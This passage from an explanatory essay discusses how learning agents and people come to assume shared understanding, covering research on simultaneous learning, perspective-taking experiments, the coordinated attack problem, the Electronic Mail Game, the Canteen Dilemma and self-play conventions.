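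In the eagerness model, let *a* and *b* start at 0.7 and 0.5 again, but suppose that neither has locked and each jumps straight to the value that would fit the other's current one. They move to 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to 0.8 instead of 1.2. Both then jump back to where they started, and the loss stays at 0.04 forever. If *a* instead locks at 0.7 because it wrongly thinks the pair has settled, *b* moves to 0.3 and the loss disappears in one step, so *a*'s mistake allows the pair to settle. More cautious learners wouldn't need *a* to lock, because if both moved only halfway, to 0.6 and 0.4, the gap would close at once.

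*Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which simultaneous learning makes a team perform worse and worse. Three agents take noisy readings of the same quantity. Each multiplies its reading by its own factor, and the team's estimate is the average of the three results. The larger the others' factors, the smaller an agent's own best factor. If all three start with a factor of 1 and repeatedly switch to their best replies at the same moment, their factors go to about 0.67, then 1.11, then 0.52, and each swing is a third larger than the last. If they instead take turns, each adjusting while the other two hold still, their factors settle at about 0.86.

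Nekoei and colleagues prove that when agents take turns learning, the team's performance always settles at a stable level as long as the rewards are bounded. No agent can then improve the result by changing its strategy alone, though the team might do better if several changed together. Taking turns is slow, so the researchers tried letting every agent learn at once, with one learning faster than the rest and the agents rotating through the faster role. In most of the 12 tasks they tested, this did better than learning at equal speeds or taking turns.

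Other researchers use the same remedy. *IB-RL* (2026), which trains pairs of AI agents for strategic dialogue, updates the two roles at different frequencies and learning rates because training is unstable when both change together. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) trains agents to land a simulated spacecraft together, with one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. Most of its training methods freeze one partner, which makes the problem stationary for the other and forces it to do all the adapting.

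Two learners don't always do better than one. In *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) study systems that translate a user's brain activity into, for example, the movement of a cursor. Both the user and the decoding program can adapt, but under the assumptions of their model, letting both adapt can't do better than combining the best fixed decoder with a user who learns optimally.

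The condition about the best fixed decoder is important because an agent that locks by mistake hasn't chosen its strategy with its partner's learning in mind. In the eagerness model this makes no difference, because for every value of *a* between 0 and 1 there is a value of *b* that fits perfectly. In a harder task, an agent might lock into a strategy that no partner could fit well.

This research gives some support to the idea that a one-sided mistake does less damage than a two-sided one, because the partner that is still learning can adapt to behavior that stays fixed. All the learners studied respond to the joint result, so the support is limited to learners of that kind. Fixed behavior is just as easy to imitate, so a learner that copies its partner could pick up the mistake.

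### Why the drift might lead to solo play

None of this explains why a failing pair would drift towards the solo strategy in particular. Research on cooperative learning suggests it would do so because a joint strategy often works well only if the partner does its part, while a safer strategy leads to a smaller loss when the partner doesn't.

*Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a simple example with three actions. Two agents share a reward of 3 if both choose action A, but there is a penalty of 6 if only one does. Suppose that the agents share the penalty too and that all other combinations pay nothing, which reproduces the threshold given in the paper. If the partner chooses A with probability *q*, then choosing A is worth

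3*q* − 6(1 − *q*) = 9*q* − 6

on average, while choosing either of the other actions is worth −6*q*. A is therefore the better choice only if *q* is above 2/5. Agents that begin by choosing at random pick A only a third of the time, so both learn to avoid it even though choosing it together would be best. A learner might abandon a joint strategy in the same way if its locked partner's play fitted that strategy too seldom.

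*The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda et al., 2026) examines how cooperation can break down after agents have learned it. It uses the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. With made-up payoffs of 4 for a stag, 3 for a hare and 0 for waiting in vain, hunting stag is worthwhile only if the partner does so at least three quarters of the time. Near this threshold the two choices are worth almost the same on average, but the result of hunting stag varies much more. The learner may then take a few failures as a sign that its partner has changed, when the partner was only experimenting. Below the threshold, every further update makes the learner less willing to cooperate, so it ends up hunting hare for good.

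Ganguly and colleagues conclude that such agents lose cooperation because they adapt too quickly. Their formula for the collapse doesn't quite show this, because in it the probability of cooperating falls towards the threshold but never crosses it. Chance fluctuations, which the formula leaves out, would have to push the probability below the threshold.

Both examples need at least one agent that is still learning. They can explain why a pair with a one-sided mistake would gradually shift to solo play, but two locked agents would keep behaving the same way, however badly they worked together. If this were the only process, only the one-sided mistake would cause a decline.

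### How much of the pattern follows

Locking alone implies a constant loss as long as the task stays the same. Either a one-sided or a two-sided mistake can do more damage, depending on how the remaining learner learns. Still, there is some reason to expect a larger mismatch when both agents have locked at the wrong moment.

Suppose a mistaken agent locks in a value 0.1 above or below the one that would have fitted, with equal probability. If one agent is mistaken, the loss is 0.01. If both are mistaken in the same direction, the gap is 0.2 and the loss is 0.04. If they err in opposite directions, the errors cancel and there is no loss. The average loss when both are mistaken is therefore 0.02, twice the loss from a single mistake. This assumes that the errors are independent, which is doubtful for two agents that have been adapting to each other.

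For a larger loss to cause a faster decline, some part of the agents must still be responding to the score. Self-benefit could be that part if it kept adjusting after an agent had locked and if poor scores raised it. This would reproduce the whole table, since a badly matched pair would drift quickly towards solo play, a slightly mismatched pair would drift slowly, and a successful pair would stay put because its scores were steady.

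But the first assumption contradicts the description of locking, and the second goes beyond it, because van der Meulen and colleagues write only that self-benefit rises and falls with the average score. Since the two agents share one score, the agent that had judged its partner correctly would drift too. The speed of decline would then depend on the size of the mismatch and not directly on how many agents were mistaken. A pair whose mistakes cancelled out therefore wouldn't decline at all.

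## How does an agent come to assume common ground that is not there, and why does the mistake last?

An agent can't observe common ground directly, so it has to infer it from what its partner does, what its partner says, or how the situation looks to the agent itself. Any of these can mislead it. The agent may mistake a pause in its partner's behaviour for a settled arrangement, treat silence or a polite "OK" as proof of understanding, or assume that its partner sees the situation the same way.

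### Mistaking a pause for an agreement

Suppose two nurses share a ward, and one does the morning medicine round every day for two weeks. The other concludes that this is now their arrangement and stops checking. But the first nurse was only covering until the new rota began on Monday, and that day nobody does the round.

The simulated card players make the same mistake when they lock too early, since they go only by whether the partner's play and the score still seem to be changing. How much a steady spell reveals depends on how often a partner that was still learning would visibly change. As an illustration, take a learner whose play changes noticeably in one game out of 20 on average. The chance that it looks steady for 20 games in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. If a settled partner always looks steady, and the agent began by thinking it equally likely that its partner had settled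 or not, then after 20 steady games it should put the chance that its partner has settled at

1 ÷ (1 + 0.36) ≈ 74 percent.

The agent would need 58 steady games to be 95 percent sure. If the learner's play changed only once in 100 games, it would need about 290. An agent that always waits the same number of games is therefore most likely to be wrong about the slowest learners.

Even a partner that has settled may have settled on a different convention. Two editors, one following the publisher's style guide and the other a dictionary, might agree on every correction to a manuscript for weeks. Waiting longer would reveal this only if they reached a word that the guide and the dictionary treat differently.

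### Projecting one's own view onto the partner

Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, apply Clark's ideas to teamwork and describe a flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami. The airline's dispatcher noticed a line of thunderstorms ahead and changed the route, with the agreement of the captain and air traffic control. A second control centre then took over the flight, rejected the change and put the plane back on its original route. The captain accepted this because he assumed that the second centre knew about the storms. But the controller there had incomplete weather data for the area and was concentrating on other traffic. The storms trapped the plane to their south, and it circled until it began to run low on fuel. The crew decided to fly through the storms to Miami.

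The captain had assumed that the controller shared his knowledge. Klein and colleagues think it is reasonable in many settings to assume that other people see events as we do, but that imagining events from their point of view is more effective.

Boaz Keysar and Bridget Bly isolated this error in an experiment. They taught people an obsolete idiom, "the goose hangs high", telling one group that it meant the future looks good and another that it meant the future looks gloomy. According to the essay *Illusion of Transparency*, each group then expected an uninformed listener to understand the idiom in the sense it had just learned.

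The better-known evidence comes from a cooperative task in *Limits on theory of mind use in adults* (2003). Keysar, Lin and Barr asked participants to move objects around a four-by-four grid on the instructions of a "director", who was secretly working with the researchers and couldn't see into some of the compartments. In one case, both people could see a cassette tape, but only the participant could see a roll of sticky tape. When the director asked the participant to move "the tape", he could only have meant the cassette.

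Hawkins and Goodman (2016) summarise the results in *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use*. Each participant faced four such cases, and 71 percent tried to move the hidden object at least once, and 46 percent at least twice. Participants tried to move it in 30 percent of cases overall, but never when it didn't fit the instruction. Keysar and his co-workers concluded that adults are "mindblind" by default and take another person's perspective only with effort.

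These participants had every reason to know that the director couldn't see the hidden object, but they didn't always use this knowledge. Strictly speaking, then, they weren't mistaken about their common ground. The experiment shows that people can act as if they share information even when they could easily work out that they don't.

Hawkins and Goodman argue that the wording of the instructions caused many of the errors. They ran the task online with ordinary participants as directors. In the first experiment, the directors had to send the original wording in the critical cases, and in the second they could use their own wording.

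| | Original study | Original wording, online | Free wording, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to move the hidden object at least once | 71% | 93% | 61% |
| Tried at least twice | 46% | 57% | 32% |
| Share of all critical cases | 30% | 43% | 24% |

Directors who chose their own words were more specific. Independent judges found that the original wording fitted the hidden object at least as well as the intended one, while the directors' own wording fitted the intended object much better. A director who knew that some objects were hidden would probably not have said just "the tape", so participants who expected a careful director had good reason to pick the object that best matched the words.

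On this account, the participants counted on the director to word the instructions so that they wouldn't have to think about what was hidden. They were wrong about how their partner would act, which comes close to mistaken *strategic* common ground. *The division of labor in communication* (Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman, 2018) found that speakers give more informative descriptions when they know their partner can see objects hidden from the speaker. The researchers' confederates were less informative than listeners expected, and the listeners adapted and made fewer errors over time. Their mistake about the partner didn't last, presumably because each wrong move revealed it.

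Some errors remained even with free wording. In the second online experiment, they were concentrated in two pairs of objects, hairbrushes and erasers, which were hard to tell apart even from the more specific descriptions. Without those pairs, the share of cases with an error fell from 24 to 10 percent. But listeners can't always rely on the speaker to avoid ambiguity. *Ambiguity, Accessibility, and a Division of Labor for Communicative Success* (Ferreira, 2008) describes evidence that speakers rarely avoid ambiguous sentences and instead seem to choose wording that is easy to produce.

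Rubio-Fernández (2017) disputes that the task reliably tests theory of mind, since participants might succeed through selective attention, ignoring the compartments closed to the director without considering what he knows. *Listeners' eyes show spontaneous sensitivity to perspective* notes that much of the later research supports the view that listeners use the speaker's perspective alongside other clues instead of adding it afterwards as a correction. So people do project their own view onto their partners, but probably less automatically than the 71 percent figure suggests.

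### Taking an answer for understanding

In another case from Klein and colleagues, airline crews in a flight simulator faced a fuel leak in one wing. One crew suspected a faulty gauge. The captain realised that a real leak would make that wing lighter and change how the plane handled, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no, and the crew took another ten minutes to establish that the leak was real.

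The plane had in fact been handling badly. The first officer was so busy keeping it level that he had lost track of the discussion, and he assumed that the other two knew about the leak. He thought the captain was asking whether he could cope. He could, and he answered honestly, but the captain took his answer as evidence about the fuel tank.

Klein and colleagues explain such errors with what Clark calls a joint action ladder, whose steps are attending to a message, perceiving its contents, understanding it and acting on it. It is usually safe to infer a lower step from a higher one, since someone who acts on a message has probably read it, but risky to infer a higher step from a lower one. The first officer's reply showed that he had heard the question, but not that he understood it as the captain did. Silence is even weaker evidence, since the message may never have arrived.

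A misleading acknowledgement is often sincere, because speakers and listeners both tend to overestimate how well a message was understood. Keysar and Anne Henly measured this in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002). They gave speakers ambiguous sentences, such as "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", each with a picture of the intended meaning. Speakers said each sentence to a listener and estimated whether the listener had understood it.

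Speakers thought they had been understood 72 percent of the time, according to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper. The University of Chicago Chronicle reported that listeners misunderstood 39 percent of the time, so the speakers' estimate was 11 points too high. Another 37 people, who knew the intended meanings, listened to recordings and estimated that the speakers had succeeded 56 percent of the time. Keysar and Henly concluded that speaking itself causes the overestimation.

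The speakers couldn't rephrase their sentences, as people in conversation usually can, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary talk. They also overestimated their success more often when the structure of a sentence was ambiguous than when a single word was. Henly suggested that they realised intonation couldn't settle the meaning of a word, so speakers seem to notice some ambiguities they can't resolve.

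A later experiment makes it doubtful that speaking is the whole explanation. In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022), Lau and colleagues asked Chinese speakers to convey particular meanings of ambiguous phrases. According to the results quoted in Language Log's *Illusions of understanding*, the Chinese listeners thought they had identified the right meaning 85 percent of the time, and the speakers put the figure at 70 percent. The results imply that the true figure was about 44 percent, so the listeners overestimated by more than the speakers did. Americans who didn't know Chinese also overestimated their understanding when they heard recordings of the same speakers.

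If asked "Did you get that?", these Chinese listeners would presumably have sincerely said yes in many of the cases where they were wrong. Having a lot in common may not help either. In two studies from Keysar's group, Savitsky and colleagues (2010) propose that closeness can lead people to overestimate how well they communicate, and Ren and colleagues (2026) found that similarity between two languages increases the illusion of understanding.

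### How the belief sustains itself

Once an agent wrongly believes that its partner knows something, the partner's ignorance can reinforce the belief. Klein and colleagues call this the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown, and it has four steps:

1. A believes that B knows something.
2. B doesn't know it, and doesn't know that it is supposed to.
3. B therefore doesn't ask about it.
4. A takes the absence of a question as confirmation that B knows.

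In their main example, a man called Gary had given a presentation in Scotland, and someone asked him to repeat it in Vienna. He couldn't go, so his colleague Dave agreed to give it instead. Gary asked his production associate, Veronica, to send Dave the presentation. Gary meant everything he had used in Scotland, including handouts for an exercise, but Veronica thought he meant the slides and sent only those. Dave didn't ask for the handouts because he didn't know they existed, and he started putting together his own materials.

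The day before Dave was due to leave, Gary dropped in and was surprised to find him under pressure. Gary asked whether he had received the presentation, and Dave said he had, so nothing seemed to be missing. Gary found the mistake only because he went through the slides with Dave and asked where the exercise was.

The absence of a question is good evidence only if B would have asked had it not known. Suppose A is initially 80 percent sure that B knows, and expects that an ignorant B would ask 90 percent of the time. If a B that does know never asks, then after one occasion without a question A's confidence should rise to

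0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 98 percent,

and after a second, independent occasion to about 99.8 percent. But if B has no idea that there is anything to ask about, it would never ask, and A's confidence should stay at 80 percent however long B is silent. A's arithmetic is correct, but it starts from a false assumption about when B would speak up. The card players make a similar error when they lock after a steady spell without allowing for how rarely a slow learner changes.

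Klein and colleagues describe how A also interprets B's later remarks on the assumption that B has the missing knowledge, and explains away anything odd with increasingly elaborate accounts. Gary, for example, could have put Dave's stress down to nerves about the trip. The discrepancy grows until something happens that A can't explain, sometimes an accident. These cases show convincingly how the process works, but not how common it is, because investigators study silence mainly when it has led to trouble.

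Sometimes the mistaken party isn't there to see the evidence. The dispatcher on the Miami flight had about 30 other planes to look after, and once he had arranged the new route he considered the matter closed. He didn't learn that the second control centre had reopened it, so he couldn't explain why he had changed the route. Speakers in ordinary conversation have a similar problem. Keysar and Henly point out that they get few reliable opportunities to learn how ambiguous they are. The listeners who adapted to uninformative directors, by contrast, could quickly find out that they had moved the wrong object.

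Klein and colleagues regard the breakdown as especially troublesome when one party abandons the joint activity without telling the other. In an example they adapt from Cohen and Levesque, Bob is following Alice's car home from a party because he doesn't know the way. If he briefly takes a wrong turn, Alice may mistake it for a sign that he now knows where he is going and drive off. Her mistake would leave Bob, but not her, believing that she was still leading him.

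### Which agents can make these mistakes

Any agent with a rule for when to stop watching its partner can mistake a pause for an agreement. The simulated card players make this mistake without representing what their partner believes. A more sophisticated agent might choose a better moment to stop, but it can still stop too early unless it watches forever.

Silence can mislead an agent that has little more than a stopping rule, such as a program that treats a message as accepted unless it receives an error within ten seconds. An agent needs somewhat more to take a reply as proof of *understanding*, because it must have some idea of what its partner could have understood.

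Projection comes closest to requiring a mind like ours. The agent needs a view of its own and a model of its partner's view, and has to fill gaps in that model with its own view. The card players in the original simulation can't do this. Keysar's experiments establish projection only for people, so we need separate evidence to tell whether language models do it too. Better theory of mind might make an agent less prone to projection, but it wouldn't help an agent that had already stopped using its theory of mind.

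## Does cooperation need true common belief at all?

An agent that checks what its partner has understood must eventually stop checking and act. People and computers coordinate all day over unreliable channels, where they can never reach common belief, with no doubt left at any level. If agents should act only once they have common belief, as the strictest view holds, then every agent that relies on common ground over such a channel is making a mistake. Since coordination still succeeds, either cooperation needs less than common belief or most of these mistakes do no harm.

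### From shared belief to common belief

Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, imagine two friends, Agnes and Bertram, climbing a mountain by different routes. They have agreed to spend the night at the top, or in a hut at the base if the weather turns bad. Each carries half the equipment they need at the top, so neither should go there without the other. Both see a thunderstorm coming, but neither knows whether the other has seen it.

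At this point they share the belief in the storm to *depth one*, because both hold it. They would share it to *depth two* if both also believed that both held it. Bertram can achieve this by texting Agnes and getting a confirmation back. She then knows that he knows, because he told her, and he knows that she knows, because she replied. But Agnes can't tell whether her reply arrived, so she doesn't know that he knows that she knows. To reach depth three, Bertram would have to confirm that he got her reply.

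If E*p* means that everyone believes *p*, each depth adds another E:

E¹*p* = E*p*, E²*p* = E(E*p*), and in general Eⁿ*p* = E(Eⁿ⁻¹*p*).

A group has common belief in *p* if Eⁿ*p* holds for every *n*, however large.

Most researchers who study this hierarchy write about common *knowledge*, which has the same structure as common belief, except that nobody can know something false. This matters here because two agents that can never *know* that everything is settled between them may still believe it.

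Some tasks need only a certain depth of shared knowledge. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, discuss a puzzle about children with muddy foreheads. Suppose Alice and Bob are both muddy, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Both know that at least one of them is muddy. But Alice thinks she might be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud, so she doesn't know that he knows. If their father keeps asking whether either can prove that they are muddy, both will always say no. But if he first announces that at least one of them is muddy, both say no to his first question and yes to his second, because each realises that the other would have said yes at once on seeing a clean forehead. The announcement contained nothing new about the mud, but it took the children from depth one (both know) to depth two (both know that both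 know), which was all they needed.

### Why confirmations never finish the job

No finite depth is enough in the coordinated attack problem, which Halpern and Moses take from the computer scientist Jim Gray. Two generals are camped on separate hilltops above an enemy in the valley. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone, so neither will attack unless he is sure the other will. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture him. General A sends word to attack at dawn. He won't attack until he knows B got the message, so B sends a confirmation. But B knows that A is waiting for it, so B won't attack until he knows it arrived, and so on.

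To prove that this never ends, suppose some number of delivered messages would be enough, and take the smallest such number. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it got through. Since the generals never attack separately, the other must attack whether or not he receives it. One fewer message would therefore have been enough, which contradicts the assumption that this number was the smallest. Zero messages can't be enough either, because B would never hear of the plan.

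*Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) states that any set of rules guaranteeing that neither general ever attacks alone also guarantees that neither ever attacks at all.

Even a reliable messenger may not produce common knowledge. In an example from Fagin and colleagues, Alice sends Bob an undated message, and both know that any message arrives within some short time ε. Once ε has passed, Alice knows that Bob knows she sent it. Only after 2ε does she know that Bob knows that she knows that he knows. Each further step takes another ε, so they never reach common knowledge, even if ε is a nanosecond. But if the two share a clock, Alice can write the time of sending, *m*, on the message. At *m* + ε both know that it has arrived, both know that both know this, and so on. A fact must become common knowledge for everyone at the same moment, because nobody can know that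 it is common knowledge before the others do.

Fagin and colleagues see two ways around the impossibility. One is to describe the world more coarsely, so that events a nanosecond apart count as simultaneous. The other is to require less, for example that the generals attack within an hour of each other. According to *A computer scientist looks at game theory*, the impossibility arises because the agents' task requires common knowledge, which they can't attain. The task wouldn't require it if the generals were willing to run a small risk.

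### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose that an agent can either act or hold back, and that its payoff depends on what its partner does:

| | Partner joins in | Partner doesn't join in |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent acts** | 1 | −3 |
| **Agent holds back** | 0 | 0 |

If the partner joins in with probability *q*, acting is worth

*q* − 3(1 − *q*) = 4*q* − 3

on average, so it pays only if *q* is at least 0.75. An agent that assumes common ground acts as if *q* were 1 and expects to gain 1. If *q* is really 0.6, it can expect to lose 0.6, and would do better to hold back. But if *q* is really 0.9, it can expect to gain 0.6, even though it was wrong to feel certain. An agent that insisted on certainty would miss this gain.

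*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that the generals can't always solve their problem by exchanging messages until they are sure enough. In the game, two players face one of two situations, and only the first player learns which. To apply the payoffs above, suppose that the situations are equally likely and that acting together benefits them in only one. In that situation, the first player's computer automatically sends a message to the second player's computer, and the two computers keep confirming each other's messages until one gets lost. If each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, the computers will send about 100 messages on average.

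A second player who has received nothing holds back, because there is probably nothing to gain. Now consider a first player who has received no confirmation. Either her message got lost, which had a probability of 0.01, or it arrived and the reply got lost, which had a probability of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The chance that her message got lost is therefore

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.0099) ≈ 50.3 percent.

If it did get lost, her partner is holding back. The probability that he joins in is therefore at most 49.7 percent, well below 75 percent, so she holds back too. The same calculation then applies to a second player who has received exactly one message, then to a first player who has received exactly one confirmation, and so on. Neither player ever acts, even if a hundred messages have got through. The abstract of *Faulty Communication* reports that the conclusion still holds with more realistic message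 timing and with more than two players.

The answer depends on the loss from acting alone. If this were 0.5 instead of 3, the threshold would be one third, and a 49.7 percent chance that the partner would join in would be enough.

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, identified a kind of near-certainty that is enough for cooperation. A group has *common p-belief* in something if each member gives it a probability of at least *p*, each is also at least that confident that all of them do, and so on without end. Once both email players have received a message, they are certain that acting together would benefit them, and they may be certain of many further levels of each other's certainty. But the player who sent the last message always thinks that message was slightly more likely than not to have been lost, so there is no common *p*-belief for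 any *p* much above one half.

If the computers send no confirmations, a single message with a 99 percent chance of arriving is enough for the players to cooperate. When it arrives, the second player is certain that both have it and the first is 99 percent sure, so they have common 0.99-belief. If both act on it, the first player can expect 4 × 0.99 − 3 = 0.96, almost as much as with perfect communication. Automatic confirmations make the players do worse because one player always ends up without a confirmation, and so has reason to doubt that the last message arrived. The players could still allow one confirmation if both understood that no more would follow. Clark and Brennan's criterion for grounding, enough evidence for current purposes, seems to work similarly, since both partners can use it to decide when to stop confirming.

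Assuming common ground without common knowledge is therefore not necessarily a serious mistake for an agent, but it becomes one if the actual chance that its partner will do its part is below the threshold.

### An experiment with coffee

Rubinstein analysed his game mathematically and only speculated about how people would play it. Bolander and colleagues devised a simpler game with the same structure, the Canteen Dilemma, and ran it with 802 people. In the game, two coworkers arrive at work by bus between 8:10 and 9:10, always ten minutes apart. Each knows only their own arrival time and has to choose between the canteen and their office. If both arrive before 9:00, they want to meet in the canteen for coffee. If either arrives at 9:00 or later, both should go to their offices. They can't communicate or agree on a strategy in advance.

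Someone who arrives at 8:50 doesn't know whether the colleague has time for coffee, because the colleague could have arrived at 8:40 or 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both have time, but the colleague may have arrived at 8:50 and not know it. Someone who arrives at 8:30 knows that the two share this knowledge to depth two, and at 8:10 to depth four, but no arrival time is early enough to give them common knowledge.

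The problem at 8:50 also affects earlier arrival times. If going to the office is safer at 8:50, then going to the canteen at 8:40 is risky, because the colleague may have arrived at 8:50. The same reasoning then applies at 8:30. A pair can rule out a mismatch only if both go to the office every time.

The researchers recruited 680 people online for the main experiment. Each started with a $10 bonus and played up to ten rounds. After each choice, they stated how certain they were that their colleague had chosen the same. A player who said they were very certain lost one cent if both went to the canteen, two cents if both went to their offices, and $9.21 for a mismatch. Two players who always went to the office and said they were very certain would have kept $9.80 each. Participants kept $2.36 on average, and only 46 of the 340 pairs finished all ten rounds with any bonus left. The other 122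 participants were students in Denmark, who played up to 30 rounds without being paid. They did slightly better, but even the best group kept only 27 percent of its starting sum.

Around 90 percent of players went to the canteen when they arrived at 8:40, and around half did so when they arrived at 8:50. When one player in a pair had arrived at 8:50, the two chose different places almost half the time. Players hardly changed their choices at these two times over the rounds, despite the losses.

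The researchers then asked what time would be safe to go to the canteen if the players could have agreed on one beforehand. About three quarters named a time between 8:30 and 8:50, and fewer than 4 percent correctly answered that there was no such time. When asked whether it would be common knowledge at 8:10 that both had arrived before 9:00, 89 percent said yes. Bolander and colleagues call this the curse of shared knowledge. People mistake a few levels of shared knowledge for common knowledge, so they try to coordinate when it isn't safe.

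The 89 percent is weak evidence by itself because, as the researchers admit, many participants may have understood "common knowledge" in its everyday sense. The answers about a safe time are stronger evidence.

However, the choices are more reasonable than they look. If a player arrived at 8:40, their colleague was equally likely to have arrived at 8:30 or 8:50. A colleague who arrived at 8:30 would almost certainly go to the canteen, and one who arrived at 8:50 would go about half the time, so the colleague would be there about three times in four. Given how the others played, the canteen was the better choice at 8:40, and a player who alone understood the argument for the office would have lost money by following it. Overconfidence was a clearer mistake. Under the game's scoring rule, a player who went to the canteen at 8:40 and said "very certain" would lose about $2.31 a round on average,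 compared with about 84 cents for one who said "slightly certain".

The argument for the office also depends on the enormous penalty. There are 12 equally likely combinations of arrival times. If both players go to the canteen whenever they arrive before 9:00, they meet there in eight of them, both go to their offices in two, and mismatch in two. This is better than always going to the office as long as the loss from a mismatch is less than four times the gain from having coffee together. For players who were very certain, the loss was roughly 900 times the gain. If each player instead gained 1 from having coffee together and lost 3 from a mismatch, they would earn an average of one sixth per round by going to the canteen before 9:00 and nothing by always going to the office, so they would be right to ignore the higher levels.

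### Partners who act at different times

In *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) argue that the usual argument for requiring common belief in joint behaviour works only if all the agents act at the same time. For more than 25 years, researchers had widely held that joint behaviour requires common belief, since each agent does its part only because it believes that the others will do theirs.

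In one of their examples, General Y can't defeat an enemy alone and has to move on before General Z arrives at noon the next day. She sets traps to delay the enemy's retreat and leaves a soldier behind to tell Z about them. At 11:30 the next morning, she receives a false report that the enemy has captured Z. Z arrives at noon, attacks and wins with the help of the traps. The generals never had common belief in their plan, because Z knew nothing about the enemy before noon, and by then Y no longer expected him to attack. But when Y set the traps, she believed that Z would attack, and when Z attacked, he believed that Y had set them.

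Agents have what Friedenberg and Halpern call *action-stamped common belief* in *p* if each agent, whenever it is doing its part, believes *p*, believes that the others believe *p* whenever they are doing theirs, and so on without end. What an agent believes at other times doesn't count.

They show what this could mean in practice with a rescue robot. An earthquake has trapped people in a collapsed building. Rescuers can enter safely, but trying to leave might disturb the wreckage. The commander could wait a week for a machine that can lift the whole roof. Instead, he sends in a team to stabilise parts of the roof so that a robot can take it off piece by piece. Stabilising it this way will make it even riskier to leave before the robot has done its work. He explains the whole plan to the team and expects the robot in two to three hours, but it is needed elsewhere and takes almost eight. When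 it arrives, he enters the plan into its system and notes that the team has done its part.

A robot that required common belief would refuse to start. After such a delay, the rescuers might have concluded that it wasn't coming, so the robot can't believe that everyone still believes in the plan. Everybody would have to wait a week for the machine. A robot that required only action-stamped common belief would start at once, since the rescuers believed in the plan while they were working on the roof.

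Friedenberg and Halpern also propose that in joint behaviour, any agent that acts for the group believes at that moment that every member will do its part whenever it should. They prove that this condition holds throughout a model if and only if the group has action-stamped common belief that everyone will do their part. The infinite hierarchy of beliefs follows easily because the condition applies to every situation the agents consider possible. If I believe that you will act only while believing that I will do my part, and that you believe the same of me, the higher levels follow. They would not follow if an agent suspected its partner of acting on a guess. When agents have to act simultaneously, as in the coordinated attack, they still need ordinary common belief.

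The rescue example shows that requiring common belief can needlessly prevent cooperation, but the example assumes that the rescuers have nothing left to do. If they had given up on the robot and were trying to climb out, it would be dangerous for the robot to start on the roof. Staying put is part of the plan, and if it counts as acting, then what the rescuers believe when the robot arrives matters.

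Action-stamped common belief can also be false. If the commander had mistakenly told the robot that the team had finished, the robot would start work with the same beliefs and might bring the roof down. The condition explains why each agent is willing to do its part, but their actions will fit together only if the agents are right about one another.

### Which mistakes are costly?

In the payoff table, acting alone costs 3. If it costs *c* instead, acting pays only if the partner joins in with a probability of at least *c* ÷ (1 + *c*). Suppose that an agent takes common ground for granted when the real probability is 0.6:

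| Cost of acting alone | Probability needed | Average result of acting at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 19 | 0.95 | −7 |

The agent is equally wrong in every row, but in the first two it makes the choice a perfectly informed agent would have advised at those odds. Its mistake causes a loss only when it changes the agent's choice. Beyond that point, both the loss and the value of checking grow with the penalty for acting alone.

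It also matters who pays when only one partner acts. In the table, an agent that holds back gets 0 even if its partner goes ahead alone. But many teams share a single score, as the simulated card players do. If the team loses 3 whenever just one of them acts, holding back is worth −3*q*, and acting is better whenever

4*q* − 3 > −3*q*,

which means whenever *q* is above 3/7, or about 0.43. At 0.6, an agent that acts can expect −0.6, but one that holds back can expect −1.8. The overconfident agent now makes the right choice, and a cautious one that held back would do three times as much damage.

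Being wrong about a partner's motives may be harmless. Friedenberg and Halpern accept an argument by the philosopher Olle Blomberg that partners can act together even if one wrongly believes that the other has a different aim, as long as the mistaken partner expects the other to do what the task requires. A mistake can also be harmless if it comes too late to affect the task, like General Y's despair after she had already set her traps.

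Halpern and Moses suggest a more general test. Agents can safely assume common knowledge that they don't strictly have if nothing they ever encounter will contradict the assumption. Two computers could treat a message that takes a nanosecond to arrive as common knowledge immediately if neither could detect the delay. But an agent that has stopped watching its partner will see very little that could contradict its assumption. The two list-checkers, for example, might never see anything inconsistent with their supposed agreement. Checking some names twice wastes little effort, but any errors in the names that neither checks will stay on the list.

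## Do agents trained together treat their private conventions as shared by new partners?

The simulated card players learned their strategy with the partner they later used it with, but many AI agents learn theirs in training and then have to work with strangers. Developers often train these agents by *self-play*, in which an agent improves by playing with copies of itself. The copies can settle on any convention that works, because each copy plays only with partners that follow it. Researchers test whether the convention works with other partners through *cross-play*, in which they train several agents separately, pair them, and compare their scores with those from self-play.

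### One light bulb, two meanings

Hu, Lerer and colleagues give a simple example in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021). Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal by turning a light bulb on or leaving it off, which loses no points, or she can give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal. She can also end the game and take 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess and take half a point.

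The bulb has no meaning until the players give it one. In one training run "on" may come to mean a cat, and in another a dog:

| | Bob from run 1 (on = cat) | Bob from run 2 (on = dog) |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice from run 1 (on = cat)** | +10 | −10 |
| **Alice from run 2 (on = dog)** | −10 | +10 |

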